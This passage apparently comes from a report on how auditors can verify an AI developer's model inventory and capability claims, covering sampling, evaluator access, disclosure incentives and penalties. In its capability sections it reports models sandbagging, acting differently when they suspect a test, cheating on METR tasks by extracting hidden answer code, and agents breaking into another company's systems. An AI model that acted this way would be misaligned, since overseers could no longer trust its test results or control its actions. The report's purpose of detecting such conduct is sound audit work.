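| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Unlike the held-back items, the sample can be properly random, because the auditor draws it from the company's records. The log must be complete, and the auditor must be able to recognise a hit. A job called "test_7" may look harmless until the engineer who ran it explains what it did. If the auditor recognised only half of the hits, they would need to check 598 records instead of 299. At 20 minutes each, even 299 records would take one person about two and a half weeks.

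If none of the 299 sampled records points to an undeclared model, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all records do. The share of models that are undeclared could be higher, because a huge training run might appear as a single job among a million, and the sample would almost certainly miss it.

Financial auditors solve a similar problem by sampling individual dollars instead of invoices, which makes large invoices more likely to be selected. An AI auditor can sample accelerator-hours instead of jobs. A hidden run of 10^25 operations would take about 6.9 million hours. If Alder had falsely described those hours among the 205 million it explained, a random sample of 87 hours from that total would have a 95% chance of including at least one hour from the hidden run.

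Sampling compute hours is a poor way to find small models, because they use so few. Sampling stored weight files works better, since even a small model has one. Sampling may not even be necessary, because a program can check the fingerprint of every large file against the declaration.

### Estimating how many models are missing

An auditor with two lists of models can try capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch have marks.

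Suppose a larger developer's evaluation logs name 40 models, its access permissions name 30, and 24 models appear in both. The evaluation logs therefore include 24 of the 30 models in the permissions, or 80%. If they also include 80% of all the company's models, the total is:

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The auditor has seen 46 different models (40 + 30 − 24, because 24 appear in both sets of records), so the estimate suggests about four more exist. A declaration of 46 models could match everything in both sets of records and still be incomplete. The estimate is rough with so few models, and a 95% range would run from 46 to about 55.

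The estimate assumes, among other things, that the company didn't add or delete models between the two lists and that the auditor matches the names correctly. If three of the shared models had different nicknames in the two sets of records, the auditor would count only 21 matches. The estimate would rise to 57, and the auditor might spend weeks looking for models that don't exist. Comparing the models' fingerprints helps prevent this mistake.

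The lists must also be independent, meaning that a model's presence on one doesn't make it more or less likely to be on the other. They often aren't, because a popular model is more likely both to have test results and to appear in the permissions. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the lists shared 28 models instead of 24, the estimate would be only 43, one more than the 42 the auditor had seen. The declaration is a bad choice for either list, because the people who wrote it may have copied it from the same records.

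The method cannot detect a model that the company deliberately kept out of both lists. Suppose the developer has three such models in addition to the fifty in the example. The lists still contain 40 and 30 models and share 24, so the estimate stays at 50 when the true number is 53. The calculation only estimates how many models both lists missed by chance, so it measures poor record-keeping better than strategic omission. To find the three hidden models, the auditor would need evidence from another source, such as a cloud provider's invoice, a large residual or an engineer who worked on one of them.

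## Checking the capabilities stated for each model

A list can include every model a developer has and still understate what some of them can do. Test results depend on elicitation, which is how testers use prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time to bring out a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without these details is really a claim about one test set-up. It cites METR's work on certain partly autonomous tasks, where changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version.

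*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since other people may get more out of the model than the developer did. It recommends that developers publish their test conditions and state what they did not test.

A developer's general promise to test thoroughly doesn't show that its testing will be thorough enough. One company's safety framework lists prompting, fine-tuning and tools as ways to avoid underestimating its models' capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the framework only 50% on this point, because the company never showed that its efforts would match those of someone trying to misuse the model.

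### Why a stated capability may be too low

Suppose Alder has now added its two missing models, bringing its list to twelve entries. In the entry for Quarry's model, Alder reports that the model failed all 30 attempts at a simulated cyberattack. ChatGPT agent's results showed that a model can fail repeatedly and still have a small chance of success. If that chance were 3% per attempt, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Alder can therefore fairly report that the model failed 30 of 30 attempts, but not that it is incapable of the attack.

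A low or missing score can have several causes, and each tends to leave different evidence.

| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested the ability | The evaluation logs contain no attempts |
| The tests were weak | Transcripts show broken tools, refusals or attempts that ended early, and better tools raise the score |
| The company reported only some results | The logs contain higher scores than the entry |
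| The company trained the model to do badly | The training data rewards wrong answers, and the parent model scores higher |
| The model underperforms without such training | Its written reasoning discusses failing on purpose, or it does better when the same task looks like ordinary work |

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that a developer could train a model to sandbag if the developer benefits from the model looking less capable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test for sandbagging by the model itself. Researchers measure the model's normal score, then put it in a situation that may give it a reason to hide its ability, and compare the two scores. An auditor who already has a suspiciously low score can disguise the same task as routine work and compare the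 new score with the first.

Models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Removing its remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment measured how the model chose to behave, so it is only indirect evidence that a model would hide an ability.

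A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Apollo Research reports that when Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal calculations, it found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, about eight times as often as the model mentioned it. Therefore, an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the transcripts can't rule out sandbagging.

The cause affects what the auditor should conclude about Alder. If the logs contain a higher score than the entry gives, someone at Alder had access to the better result, and the auditor should ask who left it out. If the model underperformed without Alder's knowledge, the entry is wrong but Alder hasn't concealed anything.

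### GPT-5.6 Sol's three results

Even a careful outside test can produce very different figures for one model. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how it counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

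How a tester counts cheating can change a model's measured capability. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those four tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed the time horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

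None of these figures is a clean measure of ability. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model for finding flaws in the test. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

An honest entry would include all three figures and explain the differences. The one below is an illustration based on METR's account.

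| Field | Entry for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Test | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 software tasks, June 2026; published after OpenAI reviewed the text |
| Cheating counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours; 95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours |
| Cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours; 95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours, well beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |
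| Reliability | METR considers none of these figures robust |
| Conduct during the test | Highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software |
| Conditions that could change the result | The prompts and the exact wording of the tasks may affect how often the model cheats |
| Other evidence | OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend suggest software and research abilities not significantly beyond the best existing models |
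| Not measured by this test | Abilities outside software, such as biology |

A company that listed only "11.3 hours" would be quoting the result of METR's standard method accurately, but readers would think the measurement was much more certain than it is. A company could mislead investors just as badly by listing "over 270 hours" to impress them.

The entry should also include results for individual tasks, because a time horizon can hide what changed. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

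A model's strong result on software tasks may also be weak evidence of how well it does other work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. METR's update includes tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

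### Comparing the entry with other evidence

The auditor should compare each entry with every logged attempt at the tests it mentions. Suppose Alder ran Quarry's model six times on a set of twelve simulated cyberattacks, improving the tools as it went, and the model solved 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 5 of them. "Typically solves 1 of 12" would be true but would leave out the most important result, the 5 solved in the last run. The auditor should also check the evaluation logs against the job scheduler's records, in case that run is missing from the logs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that full transcripts can show whether a poor result reflects a real limit or inadequate testing.

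The auditor should then rerun a random sample of the tests, first with the company's exact settings and then with better tools and more attempts. The first run shows whether the company recorded its result correctly, and the second shows whether that result understates what the model can do. Small differences may be due to chance, especially when there are few tasks. If Alder reports 40% on 100 programming tasks and the auditor gets 52% on 100 similar ones, the difference could easily be chance, because its margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With 400 tasks each, the margin falls to about 7 points, and Alder would need to explain the same 12-point difference.

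Some of these tests should use a version of the model without safeguards. A filter outside the model may block an answer before the tester sees it, making the model look less capable than it is. *FUSE* (2026) tested twelve models on dangerous chemical and biological requests and found rates of silent filtering from 0% to 78.6%. Its results for the heavily filtered models therefore partly reflect the filter, which wouldn't stop an attacker who stole the weights.

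Auditors can also compare related models. If Alder trained Quarry's model further on computer code but reports a lower programming score for the new model than for the original, something may have gone wrong with the training or the test. The lower score doesn't prove that the entry is false, because a smaller or more specialised model can be better at one task and worse at another, as OpenAI's cyberattack results for GPT-5 showed.

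How staff use a model can also reveal an understated ability. If Alder reports that a model can't manage long programming projects, but the job records show it completing them every week, the entry is probably wrong. A lack of such use is weaker evidence that a model can't do the work, because staff may avoid a capable model if it is slow or expensive. Test scores can exaggerate how useful a model is. The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest.

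Records of use are better evidence than staff opinions. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort.

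Finally, the entry must mark any untested capability as "not tested". METR explains on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited, so a missing score there is not evidence of what a model can or cannot do.

### Choosing which entries to retest

An auditor rarely has time to retest every model. The rule proposed here has no track record, but it combines the most worrying entries with some that the company can't predict. The auditor always retests an entry if:

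- the model has the company's highest score for a dangerous ability, or many staff rely on it;
- its score is just below a level that would require stricter safeguards;
- the entry conflicts with the logs, a related model's results or what staff use the model for; or
- the company answered "not tested" for a dangerous ability that a related model has.

The auditor then retests a third of the remaining entries, chosen at random after the company has signed the declaration. If four of Alder's twelve entries meet one of the conditions, the auditor picks three of the other eight. If one of those eight is false, the auditor has a 38% chance of picking it. If two are false, the chance of picking at least one is 64%. A retest could still miss a false entry, so these figures are upper limits on the chance of catching one.

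The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, which would leave less than three days to retest each of Alder's seven models if the auditor tested them one after another. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 before release had only about a week. It makes sense to repeat existing tests for most models and design new ones only for the one or two that cause the most concern.

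### How access, data and computing power affect an audit

Auditors usually ask for deeper access to a model, but they may learn as much from more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested all three together in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the target model each probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how large the probe was.

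For two of the tasks, a probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two categories | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 | Error fell by 0.04–0.10 with more queries for larger probes, and by 0.02–0.10 with larger probes |
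| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Score stayed near 0.50 with the final prediction alone; the model's raw score added 0.08 and two of its internal layers added 0.06 and 0.05 | Queries helped up to about 100 per model; larger probes rarely helped |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24–72 billion parameters | The first internal layer added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it; larger probes helped little |

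More data could partly replace access in the lie-detection task. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without internal access scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer scored 0.92. A probe with both 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99, but their average fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from their training data. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on such a probe to show that a model is hiding an ability.

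The second task is relevant when a company secretly sends the auditor's questions to a weaker model. If the auditor sees only plausible final answers, asking more questions may not expose the switch. But a capability score depends on the model's outputs, so extra attempts and computing time would probably improve a retest more than access to internal layers would. Both conclusions are inferences, since Goyal and colleagues did not test dangerous capabilities or look for missing models, and their small classifiers had only five inputs.

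Their results give auditors something to bargain with, but more data can't make up for having no access to the model at all. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

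### Levels of access for outside evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (ALs), which cover access to the model, information about it and time. They are separate from the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about internal tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries to checkpoints and versions without refusals; written reasoning; filters on or off | Statements about the results, including any that conflict | At least 20 business days |
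| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Also detailed descriptions of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Also full access to internal calculations and more control over fine-tuning | Also full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies. They based the levels on public information, so they may have underestimated the access that companies already give some evaluators.

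An auditor needs AL3 information to compare an entry with all the evaluation logs, but may not need AL3 access to the model. A company doesn't have to offer the same level for both, so an inventory auditor could reasonably ask for full test records and AL1 or AL2 access to the model. Signs of sandbagging would be a good reason to ask for access to the model's internal calculations too.

Apollo Research goes further and wants evaluators to have internal access by default wherever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or test awareness. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show this is unnecessary. This standard is useful because the company has already built the tools. But Apollo Research is neither neutral nor fully independent, because it carries out such evaluations and wrote the proposal with the nonprofit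 Brundage founded.

### Developers' security objections

Companies worry that an evaluator with deep access could steal a model, learn how to copy it or leak ways around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time.

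The fear of leaks has a precedent. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use this case to illustrate accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. They rate the risks of different kinds of access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The ratings are only indicative, some of the threats are hypothetical, and Google supported the project.

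Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, but it requires permission to change a model's internal settings, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest kind of access. They rate queries and test results among the least risky kinds overall, although they see a high risk of accidentally exposing test results. Most checks on an inventory entry need only queries and test results, so the security objection is weaker for these checks than for a full examination of the model's internals.

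The riskier checks don't require the weights to leave the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators deeper access through a controlled interface or on site, with a staff member to coordinate the work. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure computers from which nobody can export files, accounts that expire automatically, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. The auditor could also fine-tune a temporary copy, leaving the original model unchanged.

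Hurel and colleagues also want companies to log and review evaluators' sessions. This would help catch a thief, but the logs would also show which models and abilities most interested the auditor. If the people preparing Alder's declaration could read the logs, they might work out what evidence the auditor was holding back. A separate security team should therefore keep the logs and share them only if it suspects misuse.

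## Making full disclosure the developer's better choice

No check can find every hidden model, so the auditor also needs the company to have its own reasons to list everything. These depend on how the auditor treats silence, what the company loses by disclosing, and what happens if it is caught hiding something. Economists have studied the same questions for decades, mostly for companies deciding what to tell investors.

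### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a company with checkable information will sometimes reveal all of it without being forced to. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that the rest average 2.9. A student with 3.5 then gains by revealing too. Once everyone above 2.9 has revealed their grades, the remaining students average 2.45, so the next group reveals theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain.

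Full disclosure is the developer's better choice if disclosure is free, claims can be checked, and everyone knows the developer has the information. An inventory often fails the last condition, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer that lists twelve models has a thirteenth.

Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed it in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). A company with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. To apply their model to an audit, suppose a test result can fall anywhere from 0 (very alarming) to 1 (harmless), with all values equally likely. Let *q* be the chance that the company has a result to report. The company will hide any result that looks worse than silence does, so there is a threshold, *t*, at which the two look equally bad:

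*t* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *qt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

The right-hand side is what the auditor should expect from a silent company. Companies with no result would average ½ if somebody tested them, and companies hiding a result average *t*/2. Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) ÷ *q*

| Chance that the company has a result (*q*) | It hides results below (*t*) | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
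|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Prior evidence works by raising *q*. If the auditor has an invoice for biology tests on one of Alder's models, Alder can no longer pass for a company that never ran any. But Alder will behave differently only if it knows or suspects that the auditor has such evidence. Evidence that the auditor keeps completely secret can expose an omission but can't prevent one, so the auditor has a good reason to announce at the start that it holds undisclosed evidence.

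An inventory is harder than this example because it has many entries. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), economists have also studied cases in which the informed side can reveal any part of its evidence. Unravelling fails in these cases too when nobody else knows how much evidence there is and the informed side can't prove that it has no more. The auditor should therefore expect better answers to "What did this model score on this test?" than to "Do you have any other models?" Computing records let the auditor replace the second kind of question with the first. If the records show a training job in July, the auditor can ask which model it trained, and Alder knows that the auditor knows there is an answer.

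These models leave out some of what influences real companies. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the theory can explain, possibly because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. The models also assume that a company can stay silent but can't lie.

### The cost of disclosing and the cost of getting caught

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure harms the company. Suppose everyone knows that the company has a result, but revealing it lowers the company's payoff by *c*, on the same scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because competitors would learn something. Smith's condition for the threshold is then *t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*. If *c* is 0.1, the company hides the worst 20% of results. If *c* is 0.05, it hides the worst 10%, and if *c* is 0.5 or more, it reveals nothing. In this model, protecting the company's secrets lowers *c* and so makes the company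 disclose more, even if the auditor has learned nothing new about it beforehand.

For a single model, the company's choice is simpler. It does better by disclosing if:

chance of discovery × cost of discovery > cost of disclosing

If disclosing Quarry's model would cost Alder $10 million in delays and extra testing, and discovery would cost $40 million in total, disclosure is Alder's better choice only if the chance of discovery exceeds 25%.

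Alder's decision depends on its own estimate of the chance of being caught, which the auditor can influence. Suppose Alder starts at 15%. Hiding Quarry's model then has an expected cost of $6 million, so Alder leaves it off the list. Then the auditor reveals something about a different model that Alder thought no outsider knew. If Alder raises its estimate to 35%, the expected cost of hiding Quarry's model rises to $14 million, and Alder should list it.

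Suppose the auditor hands over the whole register on the first day and Quarry isn't in it. Alder learns that the auditor has missed the model and lowers its estimate to perhaps 5%, because somebody might still talk later. The expected cost falls to $2 million. Revealing some of the evidence can therefore make the company more worried about everything else it has hidden, while revealing all of it shows the company which omissions are safe.

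The auditor, lawmakers and the company's customers can also change the two costs.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Cost of discovery | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | $40 million | 25% |
| Better confidentiality | $4 million | $40 million | 10% |
| Harsher penalty | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |
| Both | $4 million | $100 million | 4% |

The design of a penalty matters as well as its size. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied sellers who must pay buyers a multiple of the overpayment if they are caught withholding information. Over a wide range of conditions, raising the multiple made sellers disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller, so silence becomes more attractive.

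The result holds when the damages multiple, multiplied by the chance of detection, is below one. If damages are three times the overpayment and the chance of detection is 25%, the seller expects to pay back only 75% of what it gained. At the same chance of detection, a fine would need to be more than four times the gain from hiding a model to make hiding it unprofitable. Dye's result also suggests that a fine paid to the state is safer than compensation for customers who relied on the list, since compensation could make them less wary of a short list.

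### Leniency and credit for coming forward

Antitrust authorities have long experience persuading companies to report what nobody has found. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has automatically granted immunity from prosecution to the first company that reports a price-fixing cartel before an investigation begins, if the company meets certain conditions. The department has said that applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller found that cartel discoveries increased just after the change and later fell below their level before it. That pattern fits a policy that first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, though it could have other causes.

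Much of the pressure to confess comes from the other members of the cartel, because only the first to confess gets full protection. An AI developer that hides a model usually has no accomplice to race against. But its employees and business partners could talk, so an auditor could give the developer full credit only if it discloses the model before someone else reports it. This would probably be a weaker incentive than a race between conspirators.

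Three other antitrust tools are easier to copy:

- **Amnesty plus** helps a company that is too late to get leniency for one cartel. If it reports a second one, it gets leniency for the second and a lower penalty for the first.
- **Penalty plus** is the threat behind that offer. If the company knew about the second cartel and kept quiet, prosecutors ask for a harsher sentence when they find it.
- **The omnibus question** asks each witness whether they know of collusion in any other product or market.

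In the mid-2000s, Justice Department officials said that about half of their international cartel investigations had begun with evidence from an inquiry into a different industry. The figure shows that people questioned about one offence often know about others, though it doesn't show how much each tool contributed.

At Alder, the auditor could ask the omnibus question at the end of every staff interview and put the catch-all question to managers. If the auditor has already caught Alder omitting Quarry's model, Alder could earn a milder finding by volunteering a model the auditor has no evidence of. If Alder didn't disclose such a model and it came to light later, the auditor would report a repeated omission.

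Economists have noticed that a company in a cartel may exploit amnesty plus by keeping a second offence in reserve to trade for a discount. Alder could similarly leave out a few trivial models so that it can disclose them later for a discount. The discount should therefore depend on how important the new model is, and shouldn't apply if Alder had already denied having it.

UK tax penalties offer a more detailed scheme. The law separates disclosures that HMRC prompted from those it didn't. A disclosure is unprompted if the taxpayer had no reason to believe that HMRC had found the mistake or was about to. The standard ranges, as a share of the tax at stake, are:

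| Conduct | Unprompted disclosure | Prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0–30% | 15–30% |
| Deliberate | 20–70% | 35–70% |
| Deliberate and concealed | 30–100% | 50–100% |

An auditor could give full credit for models in the first list, less for those a company adds after a general hint, and little for those it adds after seeing precise evidence. The UK definition of "unprompted" would need changing, because Alder always has some reason to expect discovery once the auditor has told it, from the beginning, that it holds undisclosed evidence. It would be fairer to treat an addition as prompted only if the auditor had already mentioned that model or its class.

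Some evidence suggests that credit for self-reporting attracts companies that are trying to improve. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that US facilities that reported their own environmental violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The facilities chose to report, so the policy may have attracted better managers without changing anyone's behaviour.

A private auditor has less to offer than a prosecutor or tax authority. It can offer a milder finding, a shorter audit next year and public acknowledgement that the company came forward. Leniency applications have fallen in many countries since about 2015, and a common explanation is that a company that confesses to the authorities can still face expensive private lawsuits. An AI developer would similarly worry about how regulators and customers might respond to what it disclosed, so the auditor must be clear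 about what its promise covers.

### Penalties for a false list

The AI laws in force punish some false statements, but a false inventory could easily fall outside them. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. From January 2027, New York's maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

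These sums are small for the companies concerned. If hiding a model saves $10 million, a $1 million fine alone can't make disclosure worthwhile, even when discovery is certain. Most of the deterrence would have to come from damage to the company's reputation.

The EU's penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. If hiding a model saved the company $10 million and the Commission imposed the full fine on discovery, a 2% chance of discovery would be enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

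However, that penalty applies to answers given to the Commission, and a list given to a private auditor isn't one. The contract could partly fix this by requiring the company to send the signed declaration to a regulator that can punish false filings. A company may refuse, because it would then face legal risk for honest mistakes too. A fair version would penalise only omissions that the company knew about or would have found if it had done the search it claimed to have done.

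### Whistleblower protection and rewards

Staff can raise the chance of discovery more than any other source, but only if it is safe for them to speak. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Many of the people who know about an unlisted model have other jobs, such as maintaining a data centre. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention reports to private auditors.

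CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 over the firing of three employees. The company said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. That fear would be a problem for an auditor who depends on interviews, even if the dismissals were justified.

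The audit contract can reduce the uncertainty by stating that any employee may discuss any model with the auditor without breaching their confidentiality agreement. The company should send this statement to all staff before the interviews begin. It should also promise not to try to find out who talked.

Rewarding whistleblowers may help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In a study of 216 large American corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Other differences between the industries may explain part of this gap. They also found that 82% of the employees who exposed fraud and could be identified said they had been fired, had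 quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

Brundage and colleagues proposed bounties for unaccounted-for computing power, which would bring this approach to AI. A bounty could also attract false reports, so it should be paid only if the auditor confirms that the reported model exists. Someone other than the auditor should pay it, because an auditor who buys tips would look less neutral.

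### Keeping secrets without shortening the list

Companies have less to lose from disclosure when details stay confidential, and they can keep details confidential without leaving models out. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's research, published in November 2026, lists unreleased models by number instead of name (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) and gives the approximate date each finished training, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The review also mentions a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

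The researchers understood that Anthropic's internal codenames differed from the published ones. Substitute names are fine in a public report, but they would hamper an inventory auditor. If a former employee mentioned a model by its nickname, the auditor couldn't tell whether it was Model 3 or a model missing from the list. The auditor should see the real internal names and publish only the substitutes.

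Deciding whether to redact evidence is harder. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made it "harder for others to check METR's work". In comments reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR.

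His argument is plausible for research methods but much weaker for the number of models a company has, because a competitor would learn little from that number about how to build one. An auditor can therefore accept heavy redaction of individual entries and still publish the number of models and an opinion on whether the list is complete.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving different readers different versions of the audit report. The company and the body that oversees the auditors would get the full report, as would regulators or courts when the company needs to correct something. The public would get a structured statement of what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limitations.

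### Qualified opinions and refusals to give one

A company may still withhold records or block interviews. Financial auditors respond by modifying their audit opinion under the international standard ISA 705. They distinguish a problem limited to one part of the accounts from one that could affect the whole. The same distinction would work for an inventory.

| What the auditor finds at Alder | Type of opinion | What it would mean |
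|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence, and no important gap | Unqualified | The auditor accepts the list within the stated limits |
| Alder blocked interviews with the biology team | Qualified | The auditor accepts the list except for that team's models |
| Alder withheld all its job logs and storage records | Disclaimer | The auditor can't give an opinion on the list |
| Important models are missing throughout the company | Adverse | The list is wrong |

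Without these options, a company could benefit from refusing access, because an auditor who saw nothing would have nothing bad to report. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues argue that a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result. They want reports to show separately what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software developer for data about its system. It failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data, which hindered later audits.

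The company should first get a chance to offer an alternative. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a company that objects to a request suggests one, and an independent arbitrator makes a binding decision if the two sides can't agree. Alder might offer a supervised search of its job logs instead of a full copy, which could be enough.

A qualified opinion gives a developer a reason to disclose only if somebody acts on it. American regulators generally don't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion, so managers work hard to avoid a disclaimer. No regulator, investor or insurer yet requires a clean opinion on an AI inventory. Until one does, some developers may prefer a disclaimer to full disclosure.

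### Who pays the auditor and who can end the audit

These incentives work only if the auditor is willing to report bad news. An auditor who needs the developer's money or permission has a reason to soften it.

Payment is the most obvious form of dependence. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate its work from inside the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside a company shouldn't have other significant business with it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company.

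Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. Such a limit would be difficult to meet in AI because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15%. They suggest that AI might need a higher limit, and they also want research into payment models that don't make auditors directly dependent on the company they audit. One option is a common fund, with an administrator who assigns the auditors. Developers would still pay, but they couldn't reward an auditor for a favourable report.

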